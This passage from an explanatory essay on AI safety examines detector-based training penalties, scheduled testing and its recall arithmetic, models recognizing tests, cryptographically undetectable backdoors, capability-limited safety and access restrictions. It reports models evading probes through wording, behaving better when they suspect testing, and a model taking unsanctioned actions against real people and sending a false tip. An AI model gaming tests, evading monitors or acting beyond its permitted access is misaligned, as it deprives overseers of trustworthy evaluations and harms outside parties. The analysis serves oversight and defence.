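Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with recall above 90 percent, training methods that limit exploration, a strong penalty for drift, and a second detector that plays no part in training. They used a single dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they think larger models might learn from much rarer misses. Their probe read the original model's internal activity, not that of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only through wording. The experiments therefore don't show whether models would also learn to disguise their internal activity.

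### Testing on a schedule

If silence isn't proof of safety, developers can test a model at fixed intervals whether or not anything seems wrong, just as employers replace cartridges. How soon this finds a problem depends on the interval and on the test's recall. If a failure begins at a random time and each test has the same independent chance of catching it, then:

average delay = interval × (1 ÷ recall − ½)

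With monthly tests, the average delay before a test catches a failure is about 18 days if recall is 90 percent and 45 days if it is 50 percent. But if a model recognizes the tests and behaves well in all of them, recall is zero and repeating them won't help.

Test results are also misleading when a model recognizes only some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations, recognizes 80 percent of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. It will misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. If the next version recognizes 95 percent, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 percent, and the model will seem to have improved even though it behaves the same in real situations.

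Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. Britain's AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore be only partly real, since the models may behave better when they think they are being tested.

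Reading records of a model's ordinary work gives the model no separate test to recognize, but it finds harm only after the fact. Testing also has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a classifier can plant hidden behavior that no feasible test will find.

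### Safety that depends on limited ability

A model may also be safe because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, partly because its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

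Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as models improve, perhaps without any visible sign. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In an assessment published the same day, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between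 March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a developer who kept the testing schedule from the earlier period would see about twice as much change between tests.

### Limiting what a system can do

Workplace safety rules treat respirators as a last resort. NIOSH and OSHA say employers should first enclose the hazard, ventilate the area or switch to a safer material. If employers can't estimate how much of a chemical is in the air, OSHA requires them to treat the air as immediately dangerous and therefore supply workers with clean air. By the same reasoning, a developer who can't tell how likely a model is to misbehave should start by restricting what it can reach.

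Limiting a model's internet access can protect people even if nobody detects its misconduct, and whether or not the model knows it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the test the AI Security Institute later replayed, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. Without that access, the model might have attempted the same actions, but it would have had much less opportunity to affect anyone outside the test.

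Limits can also fail silently. In the four earlier incidents at Anthropic, a misconfiguration had given the models internet access without the testers' knowledge. Such a failure is much easier to test for than dishonesty. Before each run, a simple program inside the restricted environment can try to contact an outside server, and the run can be allowed to start only if the connection fails.

The main drawback is that limits block useful work along with harmful actions. If the model in the Philadelphia test had been able to read webpages but not submit forms, it could not have sent the false tip. The same restriction would stop an agent from booking a flight or filing an expense claim. A worker with a tank of clean air can usually carry on with the job, but an agent without the tools it needs often can't. Developers therefore have to decide which actions are worth the risk, and reconsider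 when a more capable model arrives, because it may get around restrictions that contained the previous one.
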